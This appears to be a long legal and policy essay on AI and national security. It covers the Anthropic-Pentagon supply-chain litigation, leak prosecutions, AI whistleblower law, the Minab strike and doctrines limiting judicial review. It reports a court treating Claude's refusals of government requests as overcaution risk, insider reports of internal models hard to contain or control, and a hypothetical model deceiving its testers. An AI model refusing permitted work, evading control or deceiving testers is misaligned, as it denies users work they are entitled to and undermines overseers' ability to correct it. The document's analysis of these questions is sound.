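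According to the memo, Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could do neither, because it can't reach a model the Pentagon has installed, and the model stays the same until a new version replaces it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before using it, and the government offered no evidence that the tests would miss sabotage. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's model.

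That left only the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the distrust came largely from the company's public statements, which the First Amendment protects. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. First, the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic high-level clearances. Second, the government had told her that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have prevented the designation, and the refusal couldn't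 fully explain it. She also pointed to Michael's friendly email of March 4 and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model. Officials who really feared sabotage would have had little reason for either.

Lin also held that the government had violated due process by punishing Anthropic before giving it notice and a chance to respond. She relied on a decision from nine days earlier in which the D.C. Circuit said that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, was entitled to a warning before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. She reasoned that an American company with a large federal business should get at least the same protection.

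The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott, though he never withdrew it. Lin struck down the boycott and the designation under the 2010 law, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to use ordinary contracting to stop buying Claude. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had declined to answer yes or no when Lin asked whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

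### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8, with the United States at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees.

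The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focuses on how Anthropic builds Claude. The company disables certain tasks and trains the model to follow a written "constitution" of principles and values. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority therefore found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic couldn't access installed models, but the majority reasoned that the military would need new versions, which Anthropic would shape in training. Judge Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

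This is a better argument than the one about switching Claude off in mid-battle, because an overcautious model could make an operation fail even if nobody at the company wanted that. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority called this prospect "deeply sobering". But the argument applies to every frontier developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. At the oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and that description fits OpenAI's models too. The government's main example of a failed request also came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rather than the Pentagon. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with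 it to fix the problem.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy of AI regulation. It also decided that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reverse his decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Henderson argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, and so cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's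 demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her reading fits the purpose of a supply-chain law better, because an agency can respond to an open restriction by buying another product, while a hidden one may be in its systems for years before anyone finds it.

### Why the two courts disagreed

| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
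| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a military system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
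| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon properly consider milder measures? | No, the record contained no discussion of them | Yes, it could choose a clean break |

The two courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. Showing that "any person" might "manipulate" a product is much easier than showing that "an adversary" might "subvert" one, as the narrower law requires. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that narrower law, so both courts could be right about the statutes.

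The same First Amendment applies in both courts, however, and in applying it they disagreed about Hegseth's motive. They were reviewing different actions. Lin considered two social media posts full of insults and a boycott that reached far beyond the military, and she treated the designation as part of the same campaign. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion, which on its own looks much more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

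The evidence partly supports each court. Katsas's account fits the timing, since Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and would probably have held back if Anthropic had signed. But Lin's account also has support, since the boycott did nothing to protect military networks and Michael's memo cited the company's statements to the press. The refusal probably started the punishment, and the publicity then made it harsher. If so, Katsas's account explains why Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, and Lin's explains why the government also targeted Anthropic's other customers.

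Refusing and speaking are hard to separate. A company that announces it won't help with mass surveillance is both rejecting a contract term and taking part in a public debate about government power. If courts protect only the speech, a government that dislikes the speech can punish the refusal instead.

### Supporters and appeals

Outsiders filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, the ACLU, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities, but no rival frontier developer filed one in its own name in that court.

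Industry associations did file, and told the courts that their members feared similar treatment. One of them, CCIA, has since criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk. A company can support Anthropic through an association and irritate the Pentagon less than it would by filing alone. Even so, it is encouraging that the coalition was broad enough to include former officials who had run the armed forces.

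On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also objects that an American company got less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations, which normally receive notice and a chance to respond first. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse's article appeared on November 20.

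The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court paused the appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and the case was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon's contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department. They can use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can also use it.

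### How close did the dispute come to fusion?

Anthropic and the government had not merged by early 2026. The company refused a demand from the defense secretary, sued the government and kept growing while it waited for a ruling. As the injured party, it easily established standing, and the lawsuit made public Michael's memo and months of private emails. Officials publicly filed the entire record behind the California designation. None of this would have happened if the demand had been secret, as the demand on Yahoo was.

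Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it earned most of its money from other customers. Hegseth's boycott would have reduced that independence by making those customers choose between Anthropic and the military. The end of the boycott was therefore the litigation's most valuable result for internal pluralism. A company can survive losing even a very large customer, but few could survive if the government could also take away the others.

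The evidence from the rest of the industry is less reassuring. Rivals accepted the any-lawful-use term, so the Pentagon got most of what it wanted without winning its argument with Anthropic. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, later secretaries can use the same power against the next company that insists on a restriction. They may rarely need to, because executives who have watched this dispute can foresee the consequences of refusing before they negotiate. If a company accepted the terms for that reason, there would be no lawsuit, and outsiders might never learn that it had wanted different ones.

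The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Senior White House officials met Amodei on April 17, about six weeks after the designation, to discuss working together on Mythos. Around the same time, the NSA reportedly began using the model, even though it is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk. Being hard to replace gave the company some protection that the courts had not. But a developer with a weaker model would not have had that protection, and Anthropic could lose it if a rival released a better one. If no rival caught up, Anthropic might eventually become the only supplier the military could use, which would make Hegseth's complaint about a corporate veto much harder to answer.

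## Can reporters and insiders reveal what a secret AI program does?

Unlike Anthropic, a developer that accepts secret terms from the Pentagon has little reason to publicize them. The public will probably find out only if somebody inside the company or the government talks to a reporter, and American law protects the reporter much better than the source.

### The right to publish and the crime of telling

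In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the history, had copied it. The Nixon administration went to court, and judges temporarily stopped the Times and then the Washington Post from printing more. On June 30 the Supreme Court lifted the bans by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The majority held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justification required to prevent publication.

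The justices didn't rule out such bans entirely. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, and a judge blocked *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article in 1979. The Pentagon Papers contained nothing more recent than 1968. The government could more easily present an article about flaws in a model that is guarding military networks today as an immediate danger. But a ban is harder to enforce now, because a source can send the same files to newspapers in several countries.

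The ruling did not protect Ellsberg, whom prosecutors charged under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law that makes it a crime to give national defense information to people who aren't entitled to it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. In 1973 the judge threw out the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary of Ellsberg's psychiatrist's office. The act has no exception for a source who exposes something illegal, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that the public benefited from a leak.

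Prosecutors have won many such cases since. Henry Kyle Frese, a former Defense Intelligence Agency employee, pleaded guilty to disclosing secrets to two journalists, according to the Justice Department's *Former DIA Employee Pleads Guilty to Leaking Classified Information to Journalists*. Daniel Hale, who gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, also pleaded guilty, according to the department's *Former Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Disclosing Classified Information*. Frese got 30 months in prison and Hale got 45.

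In principle, prosecutors could also charge a newspaper, because the act doesn't exempt the press. They came close in 1942, when a grand jury investigated the Chicago Tribune over a story implying that the Navy had broken Japanese codes. The Navy withheld its evidence for fear of confirming the secret to Japan, and the jurors declined to indict. In 2024 Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obtain and disclose defense secrets, so no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment protects a publisher in his position.

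### Pressure on reporters since 2025

The second Trump administration has mostly restricted reporters' access and pursued their sources rather than trying to block publication. In September 2025 the Pentagon told news organizations to pledge not to gather information that officials hadn't authorized for release, even if it was unclassified, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026). Under the version issued in October, reporters could lose their passes for asking unauthorized staff to disclose certain information. Only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign, according to *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon’s escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026). Reporters who refused gave up their passes, including Julian Barnes of the New York Times, who had held credentials since 2004, according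 to the Free Speech Center's *New York Times v. Department of Defense*.

The Times and Barnes sued, and on March 20, 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled the policy unconstitutional. He found that it was too vague and partly meant "to weed out disfavored journalists", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judge* (2026). The Pentagon then issued an interim policy that closed the reporters' workspace and required an escort inside the building. On April 9 Friedman ruled that this policy violated his order. An appeals court restored the escort requirement on April 27, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense*. Friedman blocked it again in June, and on July 16 the appeals court restored it by two votes to one, as CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026)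 reported. That ruling was interim, and the full appeal was still to come.

The Pentagon has a plausible reason to escort visitors around a military headquarters. But an officer worried about a targeting system won't say so in front of an escort from the press office.

The FBI went further on January 14, 2026, when agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter who covers the federal workforce. They took her phone, two laptops and other devices. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026) calls it the Justice Department's first search of a journalist's home in a national-security leak investigation. Agents were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a Pentagon contractor with a top-secret clearance, and told Natanson she wasn't the target. A grand jury indicted Perez-Lugones eight days after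 the search on five counts of transmitting defense information, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026).

Prosecutors applied for the warrant without mentioning the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that sharply limits searches of journalists. Magistrate Judge William Porter said this omission had seriously undermined his confidence in them. The government wanted a "filter team" of officials to separate out protected material before investigators saw the rest. *Washington Post reporter’s home searched by FBI, devices seized* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026) recounts that Porter compared this to leaving a fox in charge of the Post's henhouse and ruled that the court would review the devices itself. On May 4 Judge Anthony Trenga upheld that decision and ruled that the act barred the government from searching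 the protected material. Trenga also criticized the "harassing and chilling effects" such a seizure could have, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The Post won, but Natanson's other sources had spent almost four months not knowing whether the FBI would read their messages. The Privacy Protection Act has an exception that can apply when officials suspect the journalist of a crime, including some Espionage Act offenses. A government willing to call a reporter a suspect might therefore have a better chance of reading the reporter's messages in a future case.

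Reporters have less protection against subpoenas. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment doesn't excuse them from testifying to a grand jury, and no federal statute gives them a general right to protect sources. They depend heavily on Justice Department rules, which an attorney general can rewrite. In 2022 the department generally banned compulsory demands for records of journalists' newsgathering. Attorney General Pam Bondi revoked that ban in April 2025 (WilmerHale, *DOJ Changes Policy To Authorize Compulsory Process For Reporters’ Records*, 2025), and the replacement took effect on May 2 (Federal Register, 2025). The new rules still call such demands "extraordinary measures" and require the attorney general's approval (Ballard Spahr, 2025). But in her memo Bondi also condemned leaks that "undermine President Trump's policies", which could include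 many leaks that endanger nobody.

The department soon used its new freedom. On March 4, 2026, days after the war with Iran began, it subpoenaed the Wall Street Journal over an article about warnings Trump had received on the risks of a long campaign, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ condemns Trump’s order for DOJ to subpoena journalists* (2026) cites a CNN report that Trump had ordered the subpoenas with a sticky note on which he wrote "treason". In June the department withdrew its demands for testimony from Journal and Post reporters, according to Richer and Tucker's *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters’ grand jury testimony* (2026). In July it sought testimony and phone records from Times reporters who had written about security concerns with a donated presidential plane, but it withdrew those subpoenas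 within two weeks.

The newspapers have won most of these disputes or seen the government back down. But they are large companies with good lawyers, and a freelancer or small publication covering AI might not be able to hold out as long. Because the department withdrew its subpoenas, it can also try again without facing an adverse precedent.

### What classification would do to AI staff

An employee of a private AI developer who talks to a reporter risks being fired and sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Stealing code or model weights can be a crime, but describing a safety problem usually isn't.

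If the government classified the work, the employee would need a security clearance. Courts generally won't second-guess a decision to revoke one, and an employee who loses a clearance usually loses the job. If every frontier developer's best work were classified, that employee couldn't move to a competitor either.

Employees with access to the most sensitive programs must also accept prepublication review, which means showing the government anything they write on the subject before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained any classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still made Snepp hand over his earnings from it. A former safety researcher at a classified laboratory might have to send an op-ed to the agency it criticizes. An employee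 who skipped the review and revealed classified information could go to prison.

Managers also divide classified programs into compartments, so that people learn only what their own jobs require. One team may find that a model deceives its testers while another is about to give that model access to weapons. If neither team knows what the other knows, neither can tell a reporter the whole story.

Some AI staff are already partly in this position. An employee with a security clearance may learn how a company's model scored on the NSA's classified tests and be unable to tell colleagues.

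### What employees disclosed in the fall of 2026

Staff at private developers spoke much more freely that fall. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, although he judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

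On November 24, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders can't easily check how many employees held these concerns, but the companies had to respond. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

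If the work had been classified, Coxon could probably still have resigned and said that AI might kill everyone, since that is an opinion about the technology. But a government would classify test results like those in the Axios story, so voters would have heard that some experts were frightened without learning why.

These disclosures were mostly about how the companies build and test their own models. An employee without a clearance usually has little to reveal about how an intelligence agency uses those models, so even an open company can leave the public knowing little about that use.

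### Who protects a whistleblower?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers at frontier AI developers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. People in classified intelligence work have separate protections.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Classified intelligence work |
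|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Intelligence employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and violations of SB 53 | AI security vulnerabilities, serious dangers and violations of federal law | Lawbreaking, abuse of authority, waste and dangers to the public |
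| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company | Regulators, Congress and people in the company | Inspectors general, certain senior officials and the congressional intelligence committees |
| What they can do about retaliation | Sue | Complain to the Labor Department, then sue | Mostly complain within the executive branch |
| Does it protect leaks to the press? | No | No | No, and the leak may be a crime |

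SB 53 would not have helped Coxon or Robinson much, since it doesn't protect public statements. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so an employee who thought the Pentagon was using a model recklessly but legally might have no protection, even for a confidential report. In private companies, public pressure has sometimes done more than the law to protect employees who speak out. After reporters revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between criticizing the company and keeping their shares, OpenAI dropped the practice.

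The official channels for classified complaints can work. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to an inspector general about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. The acting intelligence director at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the intelligence committees about it, and they received it within weeks. The House later impeached Trump. In April 2020 Trump fired that inspector general, and in January 2025 he dismissed about 17 others, including the Pentagon's. An AI researcher who wanted to report a classified program would have to trust that the next inspector general was still willing to anger the president.

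Official whistleblower channels are worth having even though they bypass the public, because an inspector general can look at secret files that a reporter will never see. They are weakest when the whistleblower objects to a policy that the president, the agency's lawyers and the leaders of the intelligence committees have all approved. Bush's surveillance program came close to having all of those approvals, and the public got the documents behind the phone-records program only because Snowden went around the official channels.

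### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, Maven, a Palantir military system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

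Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). It may be right. If the military's records still listed the building as a legitimate target, a planner with a paper map could have made the same mistake. Officials who speak anonymously may also prefer to blame a machine instead of the commander who approved the strike. But the speed of targeting could have contributed to the mistake even if the software worked as designed, because people who must review a thousand targets in a day have little time to notice that one of them is a school.

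Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). If he doesn't know, the company's employees probably can't leak the answer.

The press gave the public a detailed account of what went wrong long before any official one. But nobody could hide the destruction of a school, so reporters knew what to ask about. A system that puts the wrong people on a watch list leaves no visible damage, and its victims may never learn that AI was involved. Even in Minab, reporters have so far established the harm much more firmly than the cause. The government holds the logs that show what the software recommended and how long a person looked at it.

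### Should anyone train advanced AI in secret?

The government has good reasons to keep many military secrets. CBS News' *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, defended the Journal subpoenas by saying that leaks risk soldiers' lives. An enemy who learns how a targeting system recognizes a missile launcher can disguise the launcher. Details of how a company trained its best model could save a rival years of work, and a list of security holes an AI has found is dangerous until somebody fixes them. Leakers also see only part of a program and can misjudge what is harmless. They are unelected, which was also Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic.

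Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that rivals are trying to steal American AI but still opposes secret training. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he argues that there is a good chance somebody will train AGI before the end of the decade. If a company does so in secret, a small group of insiders will have to judge, probably in a hurry, whether the system is under control, while outside scientists who might have found a flaw won't know the system exists. Secrecy would also let a few executives and officials decide whom the AGI obeys before Congress or the public could object.

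Kokotajlo used to worry that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese Communist Party will find out what is happening even if Americans don't. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project when most of Congress did not. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez it was "quite plausible" that China would steal a frontier model's weights.

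This argument is strong against hiding that an AGI exists, but weaker against hiding how to build one. Spies may miss things, and what one government steals doesn't automatically reach other governments, competing companies or terrorists. The physicists who withheld their graphite results in 1940 may well have slowed Germany's bomb program.

A government could therefore keep weights, training methods and unfixed security holes secret while telling the public what its most capable models can do, how they performed in safety tests and who may give them orders. Some of those facts would still be sensitive. For example, announcing that a model can break a particular cipher would prompt foreign governments to stop using that cipher. But the Pentagon could tell the public whether software recommended the school in Minab as a target, and whether a person checked the recommendation, without revealing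 to Iran how Maven works.

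## Can courts check AI decisions made in the name of national security?

Judges, unlike reporters, can order the government to hand over its records. A traveler whom software has wrongly flagged as a terrorist could, in theory, sue and get the logs that show why. In practice, judges often accept the government's security claims or let it withhold the evidence, and in some fields Congress has barred almost all judicial review.

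### Trusting the executive's predictions

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a base in Washington State where the Navy serviced its nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a security clearance, citing convictions for assault and gun possession, two older gun convictions he hadn't disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his. Federal employees can appeal a dismissal to an independent board, and Egan wanted the board to decide whether the Navy had been right to deny him the clearance.

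The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three against Egan in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The board could check whether the Navy had followed proper procedure, but it couldn't review the reasons for denying the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about what a person might do, and that outsiders without expertise can't judge such a prediction or decide how much risk of error is acceptable. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and security affairs, he wrote, "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Justice White, dissenting, thought Congress had provided otherwise, because the civil-service laws gave employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal while protecting secrets.

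*Egan* was about one personnel board, but government lawyers have cited its language in much broader disputes. The ruling doesn't give the executive complete freedom. Later in 1988, the Supreme Court let a former CIA employee argue that his firing had violated the Constitution, even though Congress had left such firings to the agency's director.

Blackmun's argument applies only partly to AI. Officials who say that a hostile government might misuse a model are also making a prediction, and a judge is badly placed to say how much risk the country should accept. But outsiders can test what a model does, which they can't do with a laborer's future loyalty. If the government says that one model can write a cyberattack that others can't, engineers can give several models the same task and compare the results. A judge could defer to officials on how much risk to accept and still ask them to prove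 what the model did.

### Withholding the evidence

The modern state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about a plane crash. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 caught fire and crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers who died sued for negligence and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to produce it, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

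Under *Reynolds*, the head of a department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. A plaintiff's need for the evidence affects how hard the judge should probe the claim, but it cannot override the privilege once the judge is satisfied that secrets are at stake. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the accident report. The government declassified the report decades later. It described an overheated engine and poor maintenance but revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court found no fraud and turned them down in 2005.

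The Supreme Court strengthened the state secrets privilege twice in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had tortured sought testimony from two former CIA contractors for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him there. The justices still let the government block the testimony, because it would have amounted to official confirmation of the location. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men in California accused the FBI of sending an informant to spy on them because of their religion. A lower court had ruled that, instead of dismissing claims because of the privilege, the trial judge could examine the surveillance records in private under a procedure in the 1978 surveillance law. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this procedure does not displace the privilege, but it didn't decide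 whether the men's case could continue.

Under *Zubaydah*, the government could refuse to confirm in court that an agency uses a certain model to build watch lists, even if reporters had already established it, so press reports may not be enough for someone suing over a secret AI system. *Fazaga* makes it harder to use a sensible compromise, in which a judge reads the system's logs in private and tells the public only whether the agency broke the law. The government can fairly object that even a ruling without reasons may reveal something to an enemy. But *Reynolds* is a good reason for judges to at least read a document before they accept that disclosing it would be dangerous.

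### Keeping cases out of court

Congress can restrict judicial review by statute. It ended the lawsuit against AT&T by granting the telephone companies immunity, and another statute required Anthropic to bring part of its supply-chain challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit. The export control statute restricts review more drastically.

People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which lets a judge overturn a decision that misreads the law, lacks adequate evidence or has no reasoned explanation. The APA also generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and invite comments. The *Administrative procedure` section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export-control work from both the judicial review and the public comment provisions, with two narrow exceptions. A 1979 law also exempted export controls,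 but its section *Administrative procedure and judicial review* told the department to seek public comment on new regulations where practicable. The 2018 section requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations, but a letter to a single company probably doesn't count as an amendment.

There are decent reasons for the exemption. If Commerce had to announce a control and wait for comments, foreign buyers could stock up before it took effect. A full public explanation might also describe the weapon that officials were worried about.

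A company can still ask a court for *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") review, but this offers little, as the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) shows. Commerce had accused FedEx of helping with 53 unlicensed exports, mostly because its software missed recipients whose names didn't exactly match the government's blacklist. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that the department had no authority to punish a carrier that hadn't knowingly helped. The court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and ruled against FedEx because it hadn't shown that the department plainly violated a clear limit set by Congress.

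Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a case about a Xinjiang textile company that Commerce had blacklisted over forced labor. The company pointed out that the section on the blacklist mentioned threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not human rights. Judge Katsas, who later wrote the court's opinion against Anthropic, relied instead on a catch-all clause that lets the department take other necessary actions that no law prohibits. He also held that judges owe the executive extra deference when a statute concerns foreign policy or national security.

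| What the agency did wrong | Ordinary review under the APA | *Ultra vires* review of export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the statute | The court can overturn the decision | Not enough unless the agency broke a clear and mandatory limit |
| Acted on weak evidence | The court can overturn the decision | Not enough |
| Broke its own regulations | The court can overturn the decision | Probably not enough |
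| Made a rule without public comment | The court can often overturn the rule | The 2018 law doesn't require comment |

A company can also argue that an export control violates the Constitution. FedEx made this argument, and the trial judge rejected it because the department had a rational security purpose.

### The steel mills

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike hours away, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He argued that a strike would leave soldiers short of weapons. The companies sued immediately, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike.

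Later judges have relied most on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by Congress's position on them. A president is at his strongest when he acts with Congress's express or implied approval, because he has his own powers plus any that Congress can give him. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he is in a "zone of twilight", where much depends on the circumstances. If he defies Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson put Truman in the last category because Congress had set other procedures for such disputes and, in 1947, had decided against a general power to seize factories.

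*Youngstown* is a strong precedent against a president who seizes an AI laboratory without a statute, even during a war. It is much less useful against a president who acts under a broad law such as the export control statute or the Defense Production Act. The government will say that Congress approved the action, and the court will have to decide how far the statute reaches. For export controls, *ultra vires* review makes that question very hard for challengers to win.

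### Do judges give way during wars?

Many lawyers believe that courts abandon civil liberties in wartime, and usually cite *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Epstein, Ho and colleagues tested this belief in *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), using every civil rights and liberties case the court decided in the roughly six decades from 1941. They compared cases decided during wars and other international crises with otherwise similar peacetime cases, so that a change in the justices' politics, for example, wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of war.

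The justices were substantially more likely to rule against people claiming rights when the country was under threat, but only in cases unrelated to the war. Epstein and colleagues found no evidence of any effect in cases directly about the war. A war abroad might therefore hurt someone's challenge to an ordinary police search but not a challenge to a war measure.

They conjecture that when a case is about the war itself, justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask, as Jackson did, whether the president and Congress have each played their proper part. Their finding about war cases is less secure than their other finding, because relatively few cases directly concern a war, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Later research on cases involving the federal government did find justices somewhat more favorable to the president during major wars.

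If the explanation is right, an AI company that challenges a security order should do best by arguing that Congress never authorized it. But the study covers only cases that the Supreme Court decided. It leaves out disputes that end before any judge rules, and that limitation matters even more for AI.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The government had tested and approved Fable 5 before the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

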